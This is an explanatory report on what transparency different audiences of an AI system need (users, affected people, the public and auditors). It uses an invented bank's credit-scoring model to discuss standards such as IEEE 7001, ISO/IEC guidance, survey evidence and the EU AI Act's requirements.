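# Transparency requirements for AI systems: what users, affected people, the public and expert auditors each need

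## What transparency means and who it is for

An AI system is transparent to a person when that person can get true information about how the system works and why it produced a given output, in a form they can use. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, more than any other principle. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair. But it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

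The example throughout this report is an invented bank with invented figures. The bank scores loan applicants with a model that combines 20 pieces of information about each of them, and it normally refuses anyone who scores below 500. A credit officer reviewing an application wants to know whether to rely on the score or override it. The applicant she turns down wants to know why, and what he can do about it. People who have never applied for a loan may want to know where banks use such systems and whether the systems work fairly. An outside auditor wants to know whether the system does what the bank says it does.

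No single piece of information answers everyone's questions. The model's source code would be a good start for the auditor but useless to the applicant. The applicant could use an explanation such as "You would have passed with less card debt", from which the auditor would learn almost nothing. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, makes a similar point about public benefits in its *Transparency guideline* (2025). It says a system is not transparent if families who apply for aid receive only a "NO", without the reason or the circumstances in which they could qualify.

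How finely to divide the audiences is partly a matter of taste, and four groups are enough for the bank. Winfield and colleagues have five: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. A German white paper, which the Berlin research institute BIFOLD presents in *New Whitepaper on XAI*, uses seven personas, from AI specialist to basic end user.

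### How a trained model turns an application into a score

The bank built its scoring formula from records of past loans. Each record held 20 values from the time of the application (the "features", such as income, debt and missed payments) and whether the loan was repaid. Training software adjusted the numbers inside the formula, its parameters, until the formula's predictions fitted those results well. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the formula calculates a score from each new applicant's 20 values. Nobody at the bank wrote the scoring rules. They are contained in the parameters, and whether a person can read them depends on the kind of formula.

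Suppose the bank had used a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Everyone starts with 600 points. Each year in the current job adds 2, each percent of income that goes on debt payments subtracts 3, and each missed payment in the past year subtracts 40. An applicant with five years in the job, debt payments at 30% of income and one missed payment gets 600 + 10 − 90 − 40 = 480. Anyone can check this by hand and see that a second missed payment would lower the score by another 40. A short decision tree is just as easy to follow. It might check whether the applicant missed a payment last year and, if so, whether debt payments exceed 25% of income. If both are true, it refuses the application.

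The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) call this *simulatability* in TS 6254, their technical specification on explainability. It means people's ability to apply the criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. This is a good practical test as long as the features themselves are meaningful. If a linear model puts a large weight on "purchase-history component 7", people can easily do the arithmetic without knowing what that component represents.

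The bank's real model is a boosted-tree model, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. The training software builds each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. With 500 trees and three questions per tree, one application passes through 1,500 yes-or-no tests. Each test is simple, but nobody can hold all 1,500 in mind or work out by reading them what a missed payment does to the score, since that depends on the other features. Large neural networks are even harder to understand this way. They pass the input through many layers of weighted sums, with millions or billions of parameters, and a single parameter may not correspond to anything a banker has a name for.

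The bank could print out every parameter, and the reader still would not understand the decision. People use "black box" both for this situation and for systems that outsiders cannot inspect, but ISO/IEC separate the two. A *closed box* is a system from which outsiders can get only the outputs. An *opaque box* is a system whose decision process is not intelligible even to someone who can inspect all of it. If a vendor kept a three-question tree on its own servers, the tree would be closed but not opaque, and a contract clause granting access would fix the problem. Access would not make a model of 500 trees intelligible. From here on, "black-box model" means the opaque kind.

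### What an explanation of one score looks like

The bank can give reasons for a single output even if the model is a black box. A separate procedure usually computes these reasons after training, which makes them *post-hoc* explanations.

One common form is the *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Say the average applicant scores 560 and this one scored 485. The attribution divides the 75-point gap among the features: −40 for the missed payment, −35 for debt payments, −15 for a short time at the current address and +15 for a good income. The other 16 features cancel out. The best-known methods for computing these numbers are SHAP and LIME.

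A *counterfactual explanation* gives a similar input that would have led to a different decision. If the same applicant's debt payments had been 24% of income instead of 30%, with everything else unchanged, the score would have been 503 and the bank would have approved the loan.

The −35 for debt is the debt's share of the gap, and paying off the debt may not raise the applicant's score by 35 points. The counterfactual doesn't show that the missed payment counted for more than the debt. Both explanations can also be wrong about the model, because a separate procedure computes them. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does.

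The standards insist on fidelity less than one might expect. In TS 6254 an explanation can express a *rationale*, meaning what affected the system's decision, or a *justification*, which only has to be sufficient for the decision, whether or not it played any part. ISO/IEC add that an explanation for a loan applicant can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. If several things counted against the applicant, it is sensible to tell him about the one he can change. But giving him a reason that played no part in the decision is different from choosing among the true ones. If he was refused because of his postcode, and the bank's letter cites a level of debt that would also have been grounds for refusal, the letter contains a justification in ISO/IEC's sense. It does not make the system transparent to him, if transparency requires true information about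 why the system produced its output.

The IEEE draft is stricter because its definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, which Winfield and colleagues explain as neither false nor deceptive. An AI Standards Hub workshop held to inform the ISO/IEC work proposed the word "faithful". The introduction to the finished standard, the transparency taxonomy ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes transparency as stakeholders receiving "relevant information about the system", without mentioning faithfulness.

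### Rival definitions

Sources disagree substantially about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for organisations that use machine learning, uses interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. NIST nearly reverses this, using explainability for the mechanisms, or "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" and what the output means to the user. ISO/IEC, in TS 6254, use "explainability" for all of this and decline to distinguish the two terms.

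Other sources define transparency and explainability by audience. In the IEEE draft, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which proposes standard terms for work on fairness, uses *transparency* for what people without a technical background can understand. Under its definition of explainability, only experts in the relevant domain need to be able to follow the reasons. In the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability is meant to let people affected by an outcome understand it and let those harmed by it challenge it.

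| Usage | Understanding the model as a whole | Understanding one output |
|---|---|---|
| *Transparent AI* | interpretability | explainability |
| NIST | explainability (the mechanisms) | interpretability (the meaning of the output) |
| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | explainability | explainability |
| Winfield and colleagues, on the IEEE draft | transparency; also explainability if non-experts can access it | transparency; also explainability if non-experts can access it |

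So the bank learns very little when a vendor says its model is "explainable". The vendor could mean that the bank will get a readable mechanism, a list of reasons for each score, or a display that lay people can understand.

Practitioners also disagree about what the terms mean. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews with people who work with language software in industry and academia. In 10 of them, the participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, apart from any specific output. Most participants wanted common definitions. The sample is small and covers only one part of the field, but the results are broadly consistent with *Transparent AI*.

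In the rest of this report, *interpretability* means that a person can follow how a model works as a whole, and *explainability* means that a person can be given understandable reasons for an individual output, even if nobody can follow the whole model. The main reason for using these definitions is that they match a decision the bank has to make, which is whether to build a model people can read or keep the boosted trees and compute reasons for each score. The definitions don't specify an audience, so anyone writing a requirement has to name one ("explainable to the applicant").

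AESIA's definition would be harder to work with. It describes a transparent system as one that is fully interpretable and understandable to everyone who creates it or interacts with it. If the definition is taken literally, the bank's model fails it whatever the bank does, and so does nearly every modern AI system. The definition is fine as an aspiration, but it can't be used to distinguish a careful bank from a careless one.

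*Traceability* means that someone can follow an output back to the data, model version and processing steps behind it. *Auditability* means that an examiner can get the documents, logs, data and model versions needed to inspect a system and reproduce its outputs. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in March, retrains its model in June and receives his complaint in September. If nobody kept the March version, the auditor cannot reproduce his score, even if the current model comes with good explanations.

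Even the word "user" is ambiguous. ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives a loan applicant as an example of an end user. It is more natural to call the bank's credit officer the user, since she relies on the score, and the applicant an *affected person*, someone the system helps make a decision about, whether or not they ever use it themselves. A bank whose policy reads "users receive an explanation" may have promised an explanation only to its staff, not to its customers.

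### Which audiences the standards leave out

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, is the most systematic comparison of the official texts. It covers seven documents from 2019 to 2024: the EU AI Act, the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, an ISO/IEC vocabulary, an OECD classification framework, the IEEE's standard on ethical system design, a specification from the German electrical engineering association VDE, and the guideline for assessing AI systems from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. At least two team members checked each document against 24 criteria and marked each criterion yes, no or unclear. A larger group resolved disagreements.

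The study's main finding is that no two of the documents share a completely compatible conception of transparency. Full agreement between any two would have been surprising, given 24 criteria and texts as different as a statute and a glossary. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings took a good deal of interpretation, and they call the work a pilot study.

All seven documents treat transparency as specific to an audience and cover end users. All but the ISO/IEC vocabulary also mention people who are affected without being users. Only four explicitly name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly address regulators. A bank that based its transparency programme on a text that doesn't name auditors could meet the needs of its officers and applicants but have nothing ready for an auditor. Newer ISO/IEC work fills some of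 these gaps. TS 6254, for instance, has separate entries for AI auditors and regulators.

### Notice, documentation and explanation

Much of the confusion about transparency comes from conflating three things an organisation can provide. *Notice* tells people that AI is in use. *Documentation* describes the system's purpose, data, accuracy and limits. An *explanation* gives reasons for one output. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act includes all three in its description of transparency, along with traceability and informing affected persons of their rights. Guidelines from the EU research project PANELFIT follow the Commission's expert group in dividing transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication here includes both notice that one is dealing with a machine and information about what the machine can and cannot do.

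Genovesi and colleagues point out that an organisation can carry out such measures independently of one another. It can therefore do one, neglect the rest and still call itself transparent. The bank might print "we use automated scoring" on its application form without telling the applicant why it refused him. It might compile 200 pages on training data and error rates that would help the auditor but not show the officer what lay behind a score of 485. Or it might send every rejected applicant a clear and accurate list of reasons while nobody outside the bank could find out how often the model is wrong.

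ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy sorts documentation into four levels: the context in which the system operates, the system, the models inside it, and the datasets. Article 13 of the AI Act, which AESIA's guide reproduces, is mostly about the system level. It requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, the organisation that develops it, to give instructions for use to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, but not to the applicant. The instructions must cover, among other things, the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, known risks and the measures for human oversight.

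The law also sets different start dates for notice and documentation. The AI Act's Article 50, which includes the duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm summary COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, Article 13 and most of the other obligations start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the bank also runs a customer chatbot, its customers are already entitled in December 2026 to know that they are talking to a machine, but the instructions for the scoring model, which has far more influence over their lives, are not due until a year later.

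## Deciding how much transparency each audience needs

The law sets some minimum requirements, but the bank has to decide for itself how much a credit officer should see on her screen and how many years of old model versions an auditor should be able to call up. It should decide these things before it picks an explanation method. Otherwise it ends up basing its policy on what the software can produce. For example, if a vendor's product draws bar charts of SHAP values, the bank promises bar charts to everyone, including applicants who have no use for them.

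### Working from harm to requirements

A better starting point is what goes wrong when people don't understand the system. The bank lists its audiences and asks, for each one, what harm could follow from their not understanding it, how likely that harm is and how serious. It can then rate the need for transparency:

- Low: the system would be about as safe and useful without transparency, and staff could easily make up any difference.
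- Medium: the system would be less useful, and making up for that would take time or money, but nobody would be breaking a rule.
- High: people could not use the system responsibly for its purpose, or could do so only at a cost no one could justify. The need is also high if a lack of transparency would break the law or another binding rule.

Suppose the bank also uses software that reads salaries off scanned payslips and a model that holds back suspected spam from incoming email. The need for transparency is high for the credit score, medium for the spam filter and low for the payslip reader. If the payslip reader turns 2,400 into 24,000, the clerk corrects it from the payslip in front of her, and knowing which pixels caused the mistake would not help her. The spam filter rates higher because when a customer asks why nobody answered his email, an employee has to work out what happened with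 no explanation of the filter's decision.

The difference depends mostly on whether people can check an output without knowing where it came from. Nobody can check a score of 485 by looking at the applicant. The bank finds out only years later whether an approved borrower repaid, and it never finds out whether a refused one would have. So the loan officer has to rely largely on the reasons for the score.

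One rating for the whole system is enough to decide whether the detailed work is worth doing. If the rating is medium or high, the bank should consider each audience separately and count the harm to that audience, because "useful" is easy to read as "useful to the bank". An unexplained refusal may lead to a few phone calls for the bank, while the applicant may never discover that somebody else's missed payment is in his file.

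A rating is not specific enough to build from, so the next step is to write an objective for each audience. For applications scoring between 450 and 550, the objective might be that the credit officer can tell which features lowered the score most before she decides. The bank then turns the objective into criteria with targets (all invented here): in a trial, at least 85% of officers correctly name the two biggest reasons; the reasons appear within two seconds; and two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical reasons. The bank chooses its measures only after setting these criteria. They might include an explanation method, a new screen layout, training for officers, and tests of whether all this works.

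Finally, the bank compares the results with the targets. If only 78% of officers got the reasons right, it records the shortfall, judges whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, and explains its decision on whether to go ahead. The bank may still be able to justify using the system, for example if the officers who failed the trial were all new and new officers don't decide alone. But it must put that argument in writing so that an auditor can challenge it.

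If the bank runs the trial before setting its criteria, 78% will start to look like a good target. Setting criteria early also reveals conflicts between them. For example, an officer can't read a full account of all 20 features in ten seconds, and it is cheaper to discover this before building the screen.

An auditor's objective might instead be to recompute any score from the past five years, and the criterion is whether the recomputed score matches the original. Numbers and pass-or-fail tests like this are preferable wherever they make sense, because an auditor can't check a criterion as vague as "the documentation is adequate".

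### The fixed levels of IEEE 7001

This procedure leaves the bank to set its own targets, whereas the IEEE's transparency standard defines them in advance. Winfield and colleagues describe a scale for each of their five groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Each level specifies a property, and an assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 requires what well-designed systems already have or could easily add. The higher levels deliberately go beyond ordinary practice, and some depend on techniques that were still research topics in 2021. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

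Winfield and colleagues give two of the draft's scales in a shortened version for robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
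| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for end users are not, so a designer can offer a simulation instead of a manual.

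Designers can use the scales to specify how much transparency a system needs, and assessors can use them to determine how much a finished system has. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet chatbot. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual and an interactive online guide. The manual covers the risks, including that a child may come to believe the toy cares for them. RoboTED reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for all three expert groups: safety certifiers can see how its maker validated it, investigators have a data log, and lawyers can read an ethical risk assessment.

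That risk assessment showed that the original design kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. RoboTED gets level 2 for investigators on the assumption that the maker has since added one. The scheme is useful for exposing this sort of omission, because a product without a log can't reach that level. It is less useful for judging quality, since RoboTED's levels would be the same even if parents found the manual baffling or the ethical risk assessment were poor.

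The specification example is a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals, also fictional. Its maker wants level 3 for investigators, so the robot will log its high-level decisions but not the reasons for them. The maker justifies stopping there by saying that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Having to justify the levels one leaves out is useful. The bank could hardly make the same argument, because its model has 500 trees and the bank retrains it on new loans.

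Buyers of AI systems should be wary of a bare claim to "comply with IEEE 7001". Under the draft standard, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want assessors to report the level for each group.

### Rating the credit case

The end-user levels also apply easily to a credit model. A "why" function gives the reasons for a score, and a "what if" function shows what the score would have been with less debt. The ratings below are judgement calls.

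| Audience | Need, rated by harm | IEEE group and target level |
|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | High: without reasons, she has little basis for overriding the score | End users, 3 and 4 |
| Applicant | High: he can't spot an error in his data or contest the refusal, and the bank may break the law | No group of his own; as for end users, 3 and 4 |
| Public | Medium: the bank can still lend responsibly, but outsiders can't judge whether the system is fair | General public, 2 |
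| Outside auditor | High: she can't reproduce a disputed score | Accident investigators, 4; safety certifiers, above 2 |

The applicant's rating is based partly on data protection law, which, as VDE notes, may require an organisation to give people comprehensible information on how it used their personal data in an automated decision. But the IEEE scheme has no obvious category for him, since he doesn't operate the system and isn't really a bystander when the decision is about his own loan.

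The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe also fit the public awkwardly. For this group, they are about recognising a machine as a machine and knowing what data it records. That suits someone who meets a robot in a hospital corridor better than someone who wonders whether banks' models discriminate.

For the auditor, level 4 would require the bank to log the reasons for every score. Those reasons are post-hoc, so they may be wrong. Asking what harm she is supposed to prevent shows that she also needs to know which version of the model produced the score. The robot levels don't mention this.

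The fixed levels make it easier to compare systems. If one vendor's scoring system reaches level 4 for investigators and another's reaches level 2, the bank can see a difference that two separately written risk analyses might not show. The harm-based procedure fits the case better, but it lets the bank judge itself against objectives it chose, so a bank that wants an easy pass can set modest ones. The bank can use both methods. Winfield and colleagues think an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of level, so the bank can use potential harm to decide how much transparency to aim for, and state that aim as a level that outsiders recognise.

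Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, use numerical scores to compare five explanation methods for a bank's card-fraud model, which is also a boosted-tree model. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as auditability and comprehensibility, and combine the ratings into one score each for compliance, users and developers. No method scores high for all three, which fits the idea that different audiences need different things.

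However, the property scores come from a reading of the literature, not from measurements, and one step seems backwards. The fraud model blocks payments automatically, so regulators have more reason to scrutinise it, and Mestre and colleagues reflect this by multiplying every method's compliance score by 1.15. This raises SHAP from 3.40 (medium on their scale) to 3.91 (high). Higher stakes don't make a method any better, so they should raise the standard it has to meet rather than its score.

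### Do needs follow roles?

All of these schemes start from a list of groups and assume that the people in each group need roughly the same thing. Suresh and colleagues argued in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that it is better to look at what people know and what they are trying to achieve. Two credit officers have the same role even if only one of them has studied statistics, and officers, applicants and auditors share goals such as catching errors. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the IEEE standard had a similar problem. The drafters sometimes found it difficult to foresee what a group would want transparency for, and without a purpose they found it hard to determine what to require.

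The most direct evidence here is a survey about generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, questioned 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers. They asked about 13 transparency features. Six are things a user might see while using a tool:

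- labels that disclose the use of AI
- plain-language explanations
- confidence indicators
- limits on what to use the tool for
- sources
- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions behind the tool's answers

The other seven features concern governance: information on training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and ways to complain or get a review. Respondents rated each feature's importance from 1 to 5 and said whether a generative AI tool they used had it, answering yes, no or unsure.

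| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, rescaled to 0–100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability (share of "yes" among "yes" and "no" answers) | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Current practices reflect their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know or have used system cards (developers' public documents about an AI system) | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Smith and colleagues define a "gap" as importance minus availability. This gap is about 35 points for end-users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and under 20 for builders. A confidence indicator, which shows the tool's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, had some of the largest gaps, at 55 points for end-users and about 30 for each of the other groups.

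The three groups rate importance almost identically, so their gaps differ almost entirely because they disagree about what is available. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a sign of power, since builders have more say over which features exist and in what form. That is plausible, but builders may also be better at finding what is available. For example, about 80% of builders said privacy information was available, compared with 66% of end-users, and Smith and colleagues themselves attribute this difference to builders knowing where to look.

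Every group gave every feature an average importance rating of at least 3.97 out of 5, but this agreement means less than it seems to, because respondents could rate everything as important. The questions that forced them to choose are more informative. Asked for the two things that matter most when they use AI tools, all three groups favoured accuracy and privacy, though end-users chose accuracy more often than the others did. Builders were more interested than end-users in how the system works. A third of policymakers chose knowing that an output is AI-generated, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders. Policymakers who write disclosure rules may therefore be overestimating how much disclosure matters to everyone else.

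Smith and colleagues also tested whether priorities change with the task. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the Magnetic North Pole is, and picked the most useful kinds of transparency for the answer. Each group then got a second scenario to match its role:

- End-users asked about the causes of a headache that had lasted four hours. The share who put usage limits among their top three features rose from 12% to 44%.
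- Builders chose a model for a customer chatbot. The share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%, and interest in usage limits rose from 15% to 38%.
- Policymakers asked a chatbot about transparency standards for a briefing. They moved from explanations towards sources, but not towards governance features.

The policymakers work on governance, but when asked to judge a chatbot's answer, they wanted much the same things as others doing that task. This favours Suresh and colleagues' view, as does the change in builders' choices when they had to pick a model. But only the builders were asked to pick a model, so it is unclear whether end-users would also have turned to audits and benchmarks. A study would have to give every task to every group to separate the effects of role and task.

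The survey has other weaknesses. The gap is a rescaled rating minus a percentage of people, so its size in points has no clear meaning. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy. The availability figures reflect only what respondents believe. The calculation also leaves out those who answered "unsure", though they are arguably the people whom transparency has failed. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits existed.

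The sample is also skewed. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and 110 through professional networks. All spoke English, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. Only 12 lived in low- or lower-middle-income countries.

The biggest limitation for the bank is that Smith and colleagues surveyed no auditors and did not survey anyone as the subject of an AI system's decision. Unlike a chatbot user, who can take a question elsewhere, a refused applicant is stuck with the refusal. The end-users in the focus group held alongside the survey came a little closer to the applicant's position. They worried about where their data went, and one asked of the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

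Roles are still a convenient way to list audiences, because the bank knows who its credit officers are but can't know what each will be doing at a given time. The simplest improvement is to add a task to each entry. A credit officer deciding a borderline application in March needs reasons within seconds. If the applicant complains in September, the officer needs the score and reasons as they stood in March.

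### The legal timetable and the missing standards

The bank's own analysis has to fit around the EU AI Act, whose timetable changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main dates are now these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
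| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for sexual images of children or of people who have not consented; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by EU product law (Annex I) |

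If a high-risk system is already lawfully in service when the new requirements take effect for it, they apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that launched its scoring model in November 2027 and left the design alone could therefore avoid the requirements for years. The bank's lawyers would need to determine whether retraining the model counts as a significant change, which could matter more to them than the date the requirements take effect.

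The postponement was partly because the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

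In October 2025 the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Among other things, they asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The series closest to the bank's problem is prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and it has three parts:

- Part 1 covers logging. It went out to CEN's members for comment on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).
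- Part 2 covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a draft with requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector.
- Part 3 covers human oversight. The German comment period ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Even the division into parts seems to have changed during the year. In March, the Serbian entry for Part 3, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still combined transparency and human oversight in one document. Comments on Part 3 close only in October, so the end-of-year target looks very tight, and the Commission's review comes after that. In August the German standards institute, DIN, published its own specification, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026). The bank could borrow from it, but following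 a national specification does not create a presumption that the bank has met the Act's requirements.

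## Requirements for people who operate or rely on the system

A credit officer with a borderline application in front of her has four jobs. She has to read the score correctly, know what the model leaves out, notice when an applicant is unlike the people in the training data, and override the score when it is wrong. The information she needs follows from the ways each job can go wrong:

| Task | What could go wrong | What the officer needs |
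|---|---|---|
| Read the output | She takes "high risk" to mean that the applicant will probably default | What the number predicts, over what period, and how often it happened to earlier borrowers with the same number |
| Know the limits | She assumes the model took account of a job offer in the file | The list of 20 features, and the groups for which the model is less accurate |
| Notice an unfamiliar case | A farmer who is paid once a year gets a normal-looking score | A warning that names the unusual value |
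| Override | She suspects a data error but isn't sure she may ignore the score | The reasons for the score, her authority to depart from it, and the procedure |

Operators can easily misread a system's output even when the system works as designed. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype whose boosted-tree credit model labels an applicant a predicted default if the estimated probability of default is 23% or more. That threshold may be sensible, since a lender loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan. But only 26% of the borrowers with this label in the 2018 test data defaulted, so a loan officer who took the label literally would have been wrong about nearly three in four of them.

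Unfamiliar cases are hard to spot because the model produces a score for any input. A decision tree that checks whether monthly income exceeds €6,000 treats €6,001 and €600,000 the same, and the resulting score looks normal.

### Five criteria for explaining an output

A good explanation of an output should reflect the model, including its errors. It should identify the decisive inputs, hold across similar cases, make the model's confidence understandable and help the user recognise unfamiliar inputs. These requirements are too general to check, so the bank has to add targets. All the targets below are invented.

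**Reflecting the model's errors.** Suppose the model takes 60 points off a nurse's score because she has changed address four times, but her file shows that the hospital kept moving her between staff flats. If the explanation cites the address changes, the officer can see that the model is wrong. If it cites a more plausible reason, such as debt, the officer will probably confirm the refusal. To test this, the bank could take 200 past applications, replace the feature given as the main reason with an average applicant's value, and recalculate the score. The score should rise in at least 95% of cases. At that rate, an officer with 20 borderline applications a week would still see about one false reason a week, which is already a lot to tolerate. At least half of the 200 should be cases the model got badly wrong, because that is when the officer most needs the explanation.

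**Naming the decisive inputs.** In nine out of ten refusals, a list of no more than four reasons should account for at least 80% of the points that the attribution subtracts. An officer has time to weigh only about four. When four reasons account for less than 80%, the screen should show that many small factors lowered the score. A reason can subtract many points without being decisive, so for scores just below 500 the bank should also recalculate the score without each listed problem and mark those whose removal would have changed the decision. An officer who doubts a missed payment then knows whether it is worth phoning the applicant about it.

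**Consistency across similar cases.** If two applicants have nearly the same data and their scores are within five points, they should have the same two main reasons at least 90% of the time. Officers compare files, and they will stop reading the reasons if these seem to change at random. Common explanation methods do not guarantee this consistency. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to a given patient, SHAP values showed age raising the predicted risk for some and lowering it for others of about the same age.

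This criterion can conflict with the one about errors. Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values can be stable only where the model's output is stable. If two almost identical applicants get scores 40 points apart, accurate explanations of those scores have to differ too, and making them similar would hide a defect in the model. The target therefore covers only pairs with similar scores. The bank should send the other pairs to its developers.

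**Making confidence understandable.** When the screen shows a 15% probability of default, at least 90% of officers should be able to say it means that about 15 in 100 such borrowers default. The target is high because the question is easy and an officer who gets it wrong can't use the number. The number must also be correct, which is a separate, harder problem.

**Recognising unfamiliar inputs.** An application is unfamiliar if it falls outside what the bank built the model for. A salaried applicant from the next town is an ordinary case, but one whose entire credit history is abroad may not be. The bank could assemble 200 applications from people with only foreign credit histories and require the system to flag at least 90% of them, while flagging no more than 2% of ordinary applications. The limit on false alarms matters because unfamiliar applications are rare. If 10 of 1,000 applications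 a month are unfamiliar, a system that just meets both requirements would flag nine of them and about 20 ordinary ones, so roughly one warning in three would be justified. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, only one in 12 would be, and officers would soon start dismissing the warnings.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the July 2026 amendments, which did not change the wording of Article 13 or 14.

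Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It doesn't prescribe an explanation method or require a model that people can read, so the bank may keep its boosted trees. But because the standard depends on what deployers can do with the system, a bank whose staff misread the scores would struggle to argue that a long manual made it transparent enough.

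The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. The items that matter most to the officer are these:

| Required content | What the bank might write (invented) |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Helps officers decide on consumer loans of up to €50,000. Not for business loans |
| Tested accuracy, and circumstances that could affect it | Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier 75% of the time. Expect worse results if unemployment rises sharply |
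| Known or foreseeable risks, including from misuse | Officers may refuse everyone below 500 without opening the file |
| Ability to provide information that explains outputs, where applicable | Up to four reasons per score. These are approximations |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Less accurate for applicants with under two years of credit history |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | "Income" is average net monthly income over the past 12 months |
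| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The probability refers to default within 24 months |
| Human oversight measures | Officers may override any score. Team leaders may suspend scoring |

The instructions must also cover the provider's contact details, changes planned in advance, the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, and, where relevant, how to handle its logs. Qualifiers such as "where applicable" give providers considerable discretion. One could read the item on explanations as requiring a provider only to describe whatever ability the system has to explain its outputs, even if that ability is very limited.

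The credit officer herself comes in through Article 14. It requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
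- intervene or stop the system

The Act qualifies all of this with "as appropriate and proportionate". The instructions for use connect the two articles, because they must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Since the bank built the model for its own use, it is both provider and deployer, and its model developers are in effect writing the instructions for its lending department. They shouldn't treat the instructions as a formality, because the officers know no more about the model than another bank's officers would.

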